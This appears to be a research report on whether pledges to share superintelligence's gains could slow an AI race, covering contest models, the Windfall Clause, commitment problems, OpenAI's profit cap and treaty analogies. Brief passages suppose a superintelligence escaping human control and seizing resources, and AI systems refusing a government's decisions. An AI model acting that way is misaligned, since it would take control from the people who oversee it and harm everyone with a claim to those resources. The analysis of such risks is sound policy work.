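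Companies would sign a clause promising a share if they valued the extra safety more than the money. Take two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, whose race has a 23% risk of disaster without a clause. Both would agree to donate the entire windfall if their dislike of the donation were at most about 0.4. Winning would then bring no advantage, so they would take full precautions. More competitors, greater enmity or a smaller role for skill would make the race more dangerous, and the companies would then agree to donate to causes they liked less.

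These companies sign before they know who is ahead, but Bova and colleagues also consider a clause signed once the leader is known. Suppose the leader would otherwise take only enough care for a 50% chance of success. With a dislike of 0.4, promising to donate 62.5% would make full safety its best choice. It would value its remaining profits and its donation at 0.75 in total, compared with the 0.5 it could expect without the clause. But a leader so far ahead that it can already be fully safe without losing its lead has nothing to gain by signing.

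The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so nobody has to give money away while a rival refuses to join. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to withdraw during the race, but whether the winner would pay is a separate question.

A pledge to share with the loser narrows the gap between the rivals' payoffs more than a pledge to donate the same amount. With linear utility, if the winner donates 10% of its winnings to a cause that both rivals value equally, the gap shrinks by 10%. If it gives that 10% to the loser, the gap shrinks by 20%. But a company might find the donation easier to accept if it would rather fund a hospital than a competitor.

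### When both sides share the danger

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that danger alone would not stop a race, however large the danger. Suppose either country's AI would have a 30% chance of ruining both, and each country is sure that the other will go ahead if it waits. The risk is then 30% whether or not a country waits, so each country compares only winning with losing, and would make the same choice if the risk were 60%.

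Tan considers two remedies. The first is to make a careless developer liable for the damage to both sides, which would be hard to enforce after a true catastrophe. The second is to share the prize, which reduces the advantage of going first. If the danger really has no effect on the decision to race, a pledge to share is valuable because the decision then depends on that advantage.

But a rival that also fears disaster might hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm can pause and rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. In one pattern of play, the follower always races, while the leader goes a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe and then waits for safety research or its rival to catch up.

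*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models countries choosing between racing and a moratorium. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 minus the winner's advantage if it loses safely. The paper sets the safety level at 0.85 for countries that race and 1 for those that pause.

A simplified version shows how much a pledge would have to do. It treats 0.85 as the chance of avoiding a disaster worth 0, and assumes that a country has an 80% chance of winning if it races while its rival pauses, and an even chance if both do the same thing. When the winner's advantage is above 0.4, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. Between about 0.12 and 0.4, each country would do whatever it expected the other to do. Below about 0.12, each would pause even if it expected the other to race.

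In the 10,000-unit model, countries with logarithmic utility could reduce the advantage to 0.4 by pledging about 2.5% to the loser, or to 0.12 by pledging about 26%. Countries with linear utility would need to pledge 37.5% to reach 0.4 and 47% to reach 0.12. A small share might therefore make mutual restraint possible, but a much larger one would be needed for a country to pause without trusting its rival to pause too.

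Game theorists call the middle case a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, even without a pledge, because racing risks a war, a loss of control over the AI, and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. If they are right, the two governments need a way to verify that the other is holding back more urgently than they need an agreement on shares.

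In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much the prize matters. The model covers three AI companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe would ruin them all, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a prize that makes up half the industry's value.

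| Situation | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race for the prize | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize depends half as strongly on speed | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed does not affect who gets the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's formula, halving the winner's premium has the same effect as making the prize depend half as strongly on speed. The winner could halve its premium by keeping two-thirds of the prize and giving each of its two rivals a sixth, so that winning would bring half the prize more than losing. On these figures, that would lower the risk from 75% to 49%. Sharing the prize equally would lower it to 12%, but the companies would still go faster than the common rule allows, because each counts only a third of the danger it creates.

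These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the influence of the prize to whatever level makes companies race at that speed. The prize accounts for 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if one removes it first, but only 39% if the companies already count all the danger from their own research. The model still supports the general point that a prize is most harmful when racers ignore the risks they impose on others.

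In Gan's model, safety measures also cannot fully replace a change in motives, because companies race faster when safety research becomes more productive. This cancels between 26% and 34% of the improvement in the cases Gan reports. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company still gains as much by hurrying as it did before.

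### Racing out of fear, for profit or for prestige

All these calculations assume the pledge covers whatever the racers are competing for. The frightened government in the earlier example values its independence far above anything in space, so an even split of the stars would cut racing effort by only a tenth.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear can lead a rational state to accept an enormous risk. Suppose the United States thinks its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing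 control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Changing the decision to race requires making defeat less terrible. Holding back could become the better choice for the United States if it thought Chinese dominance was less than half as bad as losing control of AI, and that China would probably keep control of its own AI. Guarantees of independence could make Chinese dominance seem less bad, but a share of distant stars would make little difference.

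Companies race mostly for profits in the next few years. Gan assumes that they discount the future at about 3% a year, which makes a dollar in a century worth about five cents today and a dollar in a billion years worth practically nothing. At this rate, an AI company would ignore most of the cosmic endowment. Sharing profits, as in the Windfall Clause, would affect it more. Governments could also regulate their companies once a pledge gave them less reason to hurry, although a government that depended on those companies for growth might be reluctant.

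Some racers simply want to win. In an experiment by the economist Roman Sheremeta (2010), many subjects paid to compete for a prize of zero, so winning itself evidently had some value to them. When there is real money to win, subjects in contest experiments also commonly spend more than the standard theory predicts.

Valuing victory for its own sake widens the utility gap between winning and losing, and sharing the prize cannot remove that part of the gap. Suppose each side in the 10,000-unit race gets one extra point of utility from beating the other, which makes the gap 5 points without a pledge. Sharing would still reduce effort, but by less than the simple model predicts. Pledging 1% would cut effort by 40% instead of 50%, and pledging 10% would cut it by 61% instead of 76%. Even an equal split would leave a fifth of the original effort.

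It is unclear how far this carries over to states. Laboratory subjects play for small sums and can treat the contest as a game. A government has advisers, a budget and more time to think, and would not spend hundreds of billions of dollars on an AI programme purely for enjoyment. But governments also care about prestige. The United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo programme, largely to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union, though neither country expected to own it. Leaders also gain personally from a national victory, and a treaty would not share out those gains.

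A newer experiment is closer to an AI race. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose each round between a safe move that advances them 1 step and an unsafe move that advances them 1.5 steps but increases the chance that the winner loses everything at the end. The paper reports that people's strategies were more varied than those of leading AI language models, which tended towards extremes. The company in front takes the whole prize of 100 points unless there is a tie, so this version does not test a pledge to share. Researchers could easily run another in which the loser received 10 or 25 of the points, and see whether players made fewer unsafe moves.

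### How a pledge could make things worse

A pledge makes losing the race less bad, but it also raises the value of building superintelligence. In the 10,000-unit model, each country has 10 units today, worth 1 point. If nothing goes wrong, the race is worth 2 points on average and an even split is worth 3.7. If a disaster is worth 0, each country would rather race than give up superintelligence forever as long as the risk of disaster is below 50%. With an even split, it would rather build superintelligence than give it up at any risk below 73%.

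Opponents of a reckless project might drop their objections once they expected to gain from its success. Countries that fear losing have reasons to obstruct the leader with sanctions, sabotage or attacks. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack American data centres or chip factories to stop a superintelligence project. A pledge that removed the motive for such an attack would make war less likely, which is a large benefit, but it would also remove some of the pressure on the leader to be careful. Promising each citizen a galaxy could likewise reduce the pressure from protesters.

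Countries could usually wait until superintelligence was safer, however, rather than give it up forever, and the pledge makes waiting more attractive. Reducing the risk of disaster by ten percentage points is worth 0.2 points to a country in the race and 0.37 to one that expects half of everything. A country with a secure share could be patient, since it would lose so little of the endowment in a short delay. Its leaders might not be, because they may want the benefits while they are still in office.

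Drafters could also take the share away from any party that broke its safety commitments, though parties might be falsely accused. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a similar arrangement, in which developers can promise each other to work safely and face punishment only if they make that promise and break it. In the model, this encouraged safety where it was needed without suppressing risks worth taking.

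Checking whether rivals keep to the deal can raise the risk of disaster. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities face a 50% risk. If a 10% pledge came with inspections that revealed exactly who was ahead, the risk would rise to 63% for teams with linear utility but fall to 22% for teams with logarithmic utility.

A pledge might also slow one side much more than the other. Suppose it halves the gap in value between winning and losing for a country with diminishing returns but leaves its rival's gap unchanged. In the two-player contest, the first country would reduce its effort by 56% and its rival by only 11%, which would raise the rival's chance of winning from a half to two-thirds. This advantage for the country less easily satisfied by a share is a reason to combine the pledge with speed limits that bind both countries.

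### If nobody controls the AI

A pledge between humans would not protect them if a superintelligence escaped human control, the outcome that worries many AI safety researchers most. The superintelligence could take the resources for itself or destroy everyone who had a claim to them. No party to the pledge could enforce it, and the winner of the race could not share the resources even if it wanted to.

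A promised share gives both sides more to lose. Without a pledge, a country in the 10,000-unit model gets 0 points if its rival wins and 0 if there is a disaster, so it has no reason to care whether the rival's AI is safe. With a 10% pledge, the rival's safe victory is worth 3 points to it, which gives it a reason to warn the leader about a flaw, share its safety research or avoid speeding up the race.

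That common interest depends on both sides believing the danger is real. A government that thinks its engineers have solved the problem will see no danger in going faster, and the gap that remains after the pledge will still give it a reason to. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A pledge could make such people less eager to win without making them more worried about accidents.

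### Sharing control of the AI instead

Rivals could also avoid a race by building one AI that they control together. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a list of research problems, points out that developers have a reason to race when only one party can control a powerful system, because the first to build it can decide how the world uses it. Engineers could reduce this pressure by designing AI that takes instructions from several parties and accounts for their different beliefs and values.

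Shared control has an advantage over a pledge because it affects how the parties build the AI, as well as what happens afterwards. If one government is willing to risk everyone's safety for its own political goals, its partners can refuse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* suggests that each member of a diverse committee could have the authority to start a shutdown. A country that has only been promised galaxies has no such power over the winner's project.

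Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In an idealised version, every company immediately publishes what it learns about making AI more capable, so none can get ahead. Each company's research also advances the whole industry, so each takes into account all the danger its work creates. The companies slow down to the pace of the common rule, and the risk of catastrophe is 6%. If they share the prize equally but keep separate projects, the risk is 12%. Real companies would publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

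Joint control has problems of its own. Companies that cooperate closely may break competition law or gain too much power over everyone else. A failure at one partner can spread to the others, and committee members can persuade each other to make a mistake that an outsider would have noticed. Each government would also have to open its most secret laboratories to its rival. It could avoid this by promising a share of the results instead.

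The partners must then agree on what the AI should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that if two nations cannot settle on a policy for a jointly owned AI, each may prefer to build its own, and the race will start again. A sharing pledge could make that negotiation easier. If the partners had already agreed that each would eventually control 40% of the resources, with the rest going to everyone else, the joint system would not need to reconcile all their plans for the universe. The partners would still have to agree on how to keep the system safe and what it could do on Earth before anyone left.

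## Why losers might not believe the promise

Each side will slow down only to the extent that it expects to receive its share if it loses. But the winner will decide after the race whether to hand over that share, and by then it may no longer need anything from the loser. Political scientists have studied the same problem as a cause of war.

### How a shift in power undoes a deal

War destroys things, so two states that agree on their relative strength could usually both do better by dividing what they want instead of fighting over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments fight anyway. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which one side will later gain by breaking the deal and nobody can stop it.

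Suppose A and B both want the same territory. A war would destroy a fifth of its value, and today each side has an even chance of winning. Next year, A will be certain to win. If B fights now, it can expect 40% of the original value, which is half of what the war leaves. If B waits, A can demand 80%, which is what A could get by fighting, and B is left with 20%, so B fights now. Both sides would be better off if A gave B 45% permanently, since A would keep 55% instead of the 40% it can expect from fighting now. But B knows that next year A will be able to break the deal and take 80%.

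B may have a reason to fight even if it doesn't fear that A will attack. Fearon explains that a declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He thinks this motive has often mattered, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

The size and speed of the shift matter. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that if both sides are patient, B will fight when:

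rise in A's chance of winning × (1 − d) > d

If A's chance of winning a war is about to rise from 50% to 60%, B fights only if a war would destroy less than about 9% of the territory's value. If it is about to rise from 50% to 100%, B fights if a war would destroy less than a third. More generally, deals break down when power shifts in one step by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. If power shifts slowly, the rising side can compensate the other along the way.

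A rising state can also compensate its rival in advance, but only with what it already owns. In Forethought's 10,000-unit model, each country has 10 units today, and evenly matched rivals want at least 100 to give up the race. If one country handed over everything it had, its rival would still have only 20, so nearly all the compensation has to be promised.

Even the time spent negotiating can be dangerous. Powell points out that if a state bargains when it could have attacked, it gives its opponent the chance to strike first. A country that slowed its AI programme during negotiations would run a similar risk, because its rival might use that time to take the lead.

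### A winner nobody can punish

States keep many inconvenient promises because breaking them would lose them trade, allies and the trust of other governments. Forethought accepts that these penalties would not deter a state that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word. A country that can take control of nearly everything doesn't need trading partners or their approval.

A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to this case. It gives a country that develops superintelligence alone a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Rivals that expected this would be relying on the winner's goodwill for their independence, so they might have a selfish reason to start a war before anyone won. The essay adds that if the winner could guarantee to share its wealth and leave others alone, rivals would much prefer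 that to risking a nuclear war. On this argument, a believable pledge could prevent a war, but the pledge would be hard to believe because of the same shift in power that makes it valuable.

In the disputed territory example, B could still expect 20% after A became stronger, because A wanted to avoid the damage of a war. A superintelligent arsenal might let the winner take over with hardly any damage. The winner would then not have that reason to leave the loser anything, so the loser would have an even stronger motive to act first.

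People who expect to deal with each other again often behave honestly, because anyone they cheat can retaliate next time. But the victim can't retaliate if the cheating removes them for good. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other, even if they could otherwise live as neighbours for many years. Similarly, a country that the winner has disarmed couldn't retaliate if the winner broke its promise to share.

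Losers would have less reason to doubt the promise if the winner's lead were large but not decisive. A loser could still make trouble for a winner that broke its promise, and other countries could help. But a loser with that much power left would also need the promise less.

### What the winner would gain by breaking its word

The best reply is that the winner may lose so little by keeping the promise that nobody needs to enforce it. Suppose the winner of the 10,000-unit race has promised the loser 10%. Keeping the promise leaves it with 9,000 units, worth 3.954 points on the logarithmic scale, compared with 4 points if it keeps everything. Breaking the promise gains it 0.046 points, about 1% of the difference between winning everything and losing.

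A winner whose values are linear in resources gains a tenth of everything by breaking the same promise. The table shows the gain from breaking the promise as a percentage of the gap between winning and losing when no promise is made.

| Share owed | Gain from cheating, logarithm | Gain from cheating, square root | Gain from cheating, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 10% |
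| 50% | 7.5% | 30% | 50% |

A small risk can outweigh a gain of 1%. If breaking a 10% pledge carried a 1.2% chance of a mutiny in which the winner lost everything, a winner with logarithmic utility would do better to keep it. A winner with linear utility, however, would accept a risk of almost 10%.

Slight kindness would also be enough to make the winner share. The 1,000 units that are worth 0.046 points to the winner are worth 3 points to the loser, about 65 times as much. A winner with logarithmic utility would therefore hand them over if it cared about the loser's welfare 2% as much as its own, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues call epsilon-magnanimity. The threshold is about 17% with square-root utility and 100% with linear utility.

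The promise is therefore weakest when the winner is hardest to satisfy, and such a winner might have seemed easy to satisfy when it signed. In an earlier example, one party's utility is logarithmic except for one extra point for every 10¹⁵ units. With 10,000 units at stake, breaking a 10% pledge gains it the same 0.046 points. With 10²⁰ at stake, breaking the pledge gains it about 10,000 points out of 100,000, which is almost nine times as much relative to the value of the whole prize. A government might honestly believe when it signs that it would never miss a tenth of the stars, but want all of them once it is rich.

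The arithmetic also assumes that the winner cares only about how much it owns. A loser that received 1,000 units would be 100 times richer than it is today, and it might want revenge. The winner would still have nine times as much as the loser, but a nervous government could decide it was safer to give its old enemy nothing. A winner that was certain of its superiority would have less reason to worry, so sharing could be safest after the most decisive victory.

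### Who will be in charge by then

The people who sign a pledge may not be the ones who have to keep it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, when both thought it was in their interests. Thirty years later, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and another American president legally withdrew from the treaty after giving six months' notice.

A pledge covering distant stars would have to last much longer. If the winner's government had a 1% chance of cancelling it each decade, the pledge would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. The loser doesn't need the promise to last forever, since a galaxy it has already settled may be hard to take back. But until its probes have left, the loser depends on every successive government that controls the way out of the Solar System.

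Power could also change hands inside the winning country. Powell describes conflicts that happen because domestic factions can't make binding promises to each other, even though the state as a whole would have been better off at peace. If a small group used the new AI to seize control of its own government, it might not feel bound by the previous government's pledge. A group willing to overthrow its country's constitution would probably be willing to break a treaty too.

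The AI itself might hold the power, and as the previous section explained, a pledge between humans offers no protection against a superintelligence that escapes human control. A milder version of the problem arises if the winning government relies on AI systems to run its economy, army and probes. Those systems might refuse to carry out the government's decision, whether it wanted to keep its promise or break it.

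### Why a signature reveals so little

Fearon's model explains why a government's announcement of good intentions might not reassure its rival. In one version, a state can say anything it likes about what it would fight for before its opponent decides how much to demand. If a state loses nothing by making a false announcement, every state has a reason to say whatever would make the opponent demand least, so the opponent learns nothing and makes the same demand it would have made without the announcement.

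He gives an example from July 1914. On the 21st, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia meant what it said, but German leaders knew that it would have said the same thing if it were bluffing.

A sharing pledge has the same weakness, because governments don't give up any space resources when they sign it. Suppose 30% of governments would keep the promise if they won. If every government would sign, the chance that a given signatory would keep the promise is still 30%. Even if a fifth of the governments that would break it refused to sign, that chance would rise only to about 35%.

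The Windfall Clause for AI companies faces the same trade-off. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that signing it would meaningfully signal that a company supports using AI for everyone's benefit. But they also recommend the clause partly because its expected cost is so low. A lower cost means more companies will sign, but it also makes signing weaker evidence of their support. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that the clause probably can't solve the problem of companies deliberately ignoring their legal commitments.

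A signature could be better evidence of sincerity if signing required a sacrifice. Fearon lists five ways that states back their announcements with sacrifices or risks, including moving troops, signing alliances and making statements that would embarrass them at home if they proved false. Only the last has an obvious equivalent here. A president who fought the legislature for a long time to give China a tenth of the stars would suffer serious political damage, and few would accept that for a treaty they meant to break. But the fight would be better evidence of that president's intentions than of the intentions of whoever was in office when the race ended.

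### What a doubtful promise is worth

A country can gain something from a mutual pledge without being sure its rival will keep it. Suppose two evenly matched countries in the 10,000-unit model each promise the loser 10%. Without a pledge, the gap between winning and losing is 4 points. With the pledge, a winner that keeps its promise gets 3.954 points. A loser gets 3 points if its rival keeps the promise and 0 if the rival breaks it.

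A fully trusted pledge would cut the gap between winning and losing by 76%. If the country thinks there is only a 50% chance that its rival will keep the pledge, losing is worth 1.5 points on average, and the gap falls by 39%, to about 2.45 points. If it thinks the chance is 10%, losing is worth 0.3 points, and the gap falls by only 9%. In the simple contest from the previous section, each side's effort would fall by the same percentages if both held the same beliefs.

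If the country is as likely to cheat as its rival, the cuts are slightly smaller, at 38% and 8%. If both countries have linear utility and might cheat, a 10% pledge narrows the gap by 10% when it has a 50% chance of being kept, and by 2% when it has a 10% chance.

A generous pledge loses most of its effect when the other side doubts it. A 10% pledge that a country only half believes would narrow the gap by 39%, but so would a pledge of about a third of 1% that it fully trusted. Promising more doesn't help much. If both sides promised an even split and each still gave the other a 50% chance of paying, the gap would narrow by 54% instead of 39%. But an even split is much more tempting to break, as the earlier table shows. If each side's confidence in the other fell below about 34%, the even split would do less to slow the race than the half-believed 10% pledge.

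Doubt weakens a pledge less as insurance than as a way to calm the race. Without a pledge, the race is worth as much to each country as a guaranteed 100 units. A 10% pledge raises this to about 530 units if the countries think it has a 50% chance of being paid, and to about 134 if they think it has a 10% chance. Two governments could therefore sensibly sign a pledge they doubted, while racing nearly as hard as before.

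Trusting the pledge too much can be worse than trusting it too little. Suppose one country fully believes in the 10% pledge, while its rival plans to break it and expects the other country to do the same. The trusting country sees a gap of less than 1 point and relaxes, while its rival still sees the full 4. In the simple contest, this reduces the trusting country's chance of winning from 50% to 19%, and it would receive nothing if it lost. A government that suspected this might happen would be unwilling to slow down first.

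### OpenAI's profit cap

The best-known promise by an AI company to share its gains lasted about six years. When OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit company in March 2019, it capped what investors and employees could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Everything above the caps would belong to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe investors and staff, so the non-profit would have received nearly all of an enormous windfall. But OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

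OpenAI apparently loosened its profit cap before removing it. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites two reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would exceed 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

Investors wanted the profit cap removed. According to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company adopted a structure without profit caps. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would switch to ordinary shares. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the old structure had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors.

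The change took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion.

Whether the non-profit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps had limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would get nothing under the caps and $260 billion under the new terms. If it were worth $10 trillion, the non-profit would get $9 trillion under the caps and $2.6 trillion under the new terms, leaving aside the possible extra shares. The new terms are therefore better for the non-profit if OpenAI is moderately successful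 but worse if it is extremely successful, which is the case a sharing pledge is meant for.

The money is also slow to reach anybody. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the foundation would begin by committing $25 billion to health and to protecting society from the risks of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the foundation's 2025 grants at about $41 million, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end OpenAI holdings. This is a slightly unfair measure of generosity because the foundation had held its new stake for only two months.

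OpenAI abandoned the cap without having a decisive strategic advantage, because it needed money and investors disliked the promise. A country that had already won an AI race wouldn't face that pressure. But OpenAI also had to negotiate with the attorneys general of California and Delaware for nearly a year. The non-profit kept control of the company, and Taylor says the talks led to several changes. A superpower that had won the race wouldn't have to satisfy officials like these.

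### Vaccine doses for poorer countries

Rich countries mostly kept their promises to share Covid vaccines, but too late for many people who needed them. COVAX, an international scheme to supply vaccines to countries at every income level, began in 2020 and aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. It shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022.

In June 2021, the G7, a group of rich democracies, promised to donate 870 million Covid vaccine doses over the following year, mainly through COVAX. That October, the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group, counted 261 million doses delivered out of 1.8 billion that rich countries had promised, although many were not due until 2022. Some doses arrived so close to their expiry date that the recipients had to refuse them. By June 2022, the G7 said it had provided more than 1.1 billion doses, well above its target, but by then COVAX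 had more vaccine than countries were asking for.

The donors could easily afford the doses. At about $7 each, roughly what the United States paid for the Pfizer vaccines it donated, 870 million doses would cost $6 billion, less than a five-thousandth of the G7's annual output. So even when a promise costs a government little money, it may still put its own citizens first if supplies are short. Similarly, the winner of an AI race might be willing to share distant galaxies but insist on using the Sun's output first. By the time it had plenty to spare, the loser might no longer be able to use its share.

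Some of the delay was outside the donors' control. Manufacturers fell behind, and India, which was supposed to supply much of COVAX's vaccine, restricted exports during its own outbreak. The donors' promise should have been easier to keep than an AI race winner's, because they were helping poor countries rather than military rivals. On the other hand, vaccines were scarce in 2021, whereas a winner would have more stars than it could use for an extremely long time.

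### Mining the deep seabed

The promise to share deep-seabed minerals lost most of its generous terms before anyone had mined the seabed commercially. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction the common heritage of mankind. A mining company could choose to pay an international authority 5% of the value of its metals for the first ten years and 12% after that. The convention also created an international mining company, the Enterprise. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, private miners had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms.

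The industrial countries that had the technology objected. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and others signed but held off ratifying. In July 1994, a few months before the convention came into force, a new agreement cancelled the compulsory sale of technology and replaced the fixed payment rates with a general rule that payments should be fair and similar to those for mining on land. It also freed governments from having to finance the Enterprise's first mine. Most industrial countries then joined, though the United States still has not.

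Companies that apply for a mining area must still usually offer a second area of similar value for the Enterprise or developing countries to use. This requirement may have survived because the companies could accept giving up half of what they surveyed if they could keep their machines and most of their profits.

The industrial countries got the new terms without any of them having a decisive strategic advantage, because they could stay out and were the most likely to do the mining. The stronger side in an AI race would have the same kind of leverage long before it won. In April 2025, President Trump went further and ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

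However, the United States didn't break a promise, because it never promised to share under the convention. Most developing countries also accepted the 1994 changes as a compromise, because a treaty without the industrial powers would have produced little to share. A loser could expect worse from a winner that didn't need its consent. The case is most relevant to how a pledge is drafted, since one that the likely winners find too demanding may look generous for a decade and then lose its terms just as they begin to matter.

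### The Panama Canal

Powerful states do sometimes keep expensive promises to weak ones. In September 1977, President Carter signed treaties to give Panama control of the Panama Canal at the end of 1999. Until then, Panama would receive a payment for each ton of shipping that passed through. The United States kept its promise even though Panama had no hope of taking the canal by force.

The promise to hand over the Panama Canal survived several changes of leadership. The Senate approved each treaty by 68 votes to 32, one more than necessary. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against giving up the canal, but as president he left the treaties in place. His administration withheld payments in 1988 during its dispute with Manuel Noriega, Panama's military ruler, and in December 1989 Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, sent in more than 20,000 troops to remove Noriega. The United States could then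 have kept the canal, but it handed it over on 31 December 1999, as agreed.

The United States kept its promise to hand over the Panama Canal, which fits the argument that promises are easier to keep when they require giving up little. The canal was a tiny part of American wealth by then, American ships could keep using it, and the treaties let the United States defend it against any threat to its neutrality. For Panama, it was by far the country's most valuable asset. The gap between its value to each side resembles the gap between 0.046 and 3 points in the model.

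But the United States needed other countries. Anger over the canal had led to deadly riots in 1964, and breaking the treaties would have damaged American relations throughout Latin America. A power that could ignore the whole world would lose that reason to keep its word. The promise to Panama also had a fixed date, after which Panama had the canal and needed no further American signature. Even so, President Trump said in his inaugural address in January 2025 that the United States was taking the canal back.

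## What could make a pledge binding

The United States kept its promise to Panama when it still needed other countries. The winner of an AI race may not need anyone, so whatever binds it has to be in place before the race ends, while its rival can still insist on it. Forethought reviews several ways to do this in its paper on early agreements. It is unsure whether a deal with such high stakes is possible, but is more hopeful than not.

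### Growing in step

One approach is to prevent either power from winning outright. The two would agree to grow at the same pace, roughly keeping the balance they started with. If one grew too fast or took more than its share of a new resource, the other would retaliate. According to Forethought, for this to work, each side must be able to see how strong the other is, no single breach can be large enough to decide the contest, and both sides must be patient enough to value the cooperation they would lose by cheating.

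Suppose a side that breaks the pledge makes a one-off gain but then loses 1 point every year because its rival retaliates. If it values each year's points 5% less than the previous year's, the future losses are equivalent to losing 20 points today, so it will keep the pledge if the gain from breaking it is less than 20 points. The table shows how much weaker the deterrent becomes under other assumptions.

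| What the would-be cheat expects | Largest gain it would resist |
|---|---|
| Punishment every year, forever | 20 points |
| An even chance that the rival never notices | 10 points |
| Punishment every year, but its leaders care only about the next four | 3.5 points |
| A 20% chance each year of becoming too strong to punish | 3.2 points |

The last row is the most worrying because, as the two sides get closer to superintelligence, each has more reason to expect that soon nobody will be able to punish it.

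The size of a single breach matters for the reason Powell gave in his work on war. By his formula, if a war would destroy a tenth of what the two sides are fighting over, a patient country will tolerate a rise of up to 11 percentage points in its rival's chance of winning. An AI breakthrough that took the rival from even odds to near certainty would raise that chance by nearly 50 points, far more than the country would tolerate.

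The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty met these conditions for most of the time it was in force. It allowed each side a hundred interceptors at each of two sites, later one, and each side checked the other by satellite. In 1983, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The radar would take years to finish and could not win a war by itself, so the United States had time to protest and to make the radar's removal a condition of further arms treaties. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

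A better AI system is much easier to hide than a radar. In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter in an online discussion of the scenario asked how such a deal could stay stable once both governments knew how to run superintelligence very efficiently, since each could then secretly run many copies. Both might hold back for fear of losing control, but the commenter thought this would require much stronger conviction than the deal had needed until then.

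Fast growth also leaves less time to catch a cheat. Suppose both economies are meant to double every year, but one secretly doubles every six months. It will be 6% larger than its rival after a month and twice as large after a year. If the agreed pace is a doubling every month and the cheat grows twice as fast, it will be twice as large after a month and about 4,000 times as large after a year. If growth speeds up like this, inspections that were frequent enough at the start will soon be too infrequent to be useful.

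Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification a key part of their proposed agreement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres visible to satellites. They also argue that inspection need not be perfect. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. The 0 corrects what looks like a slip in their printed table. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

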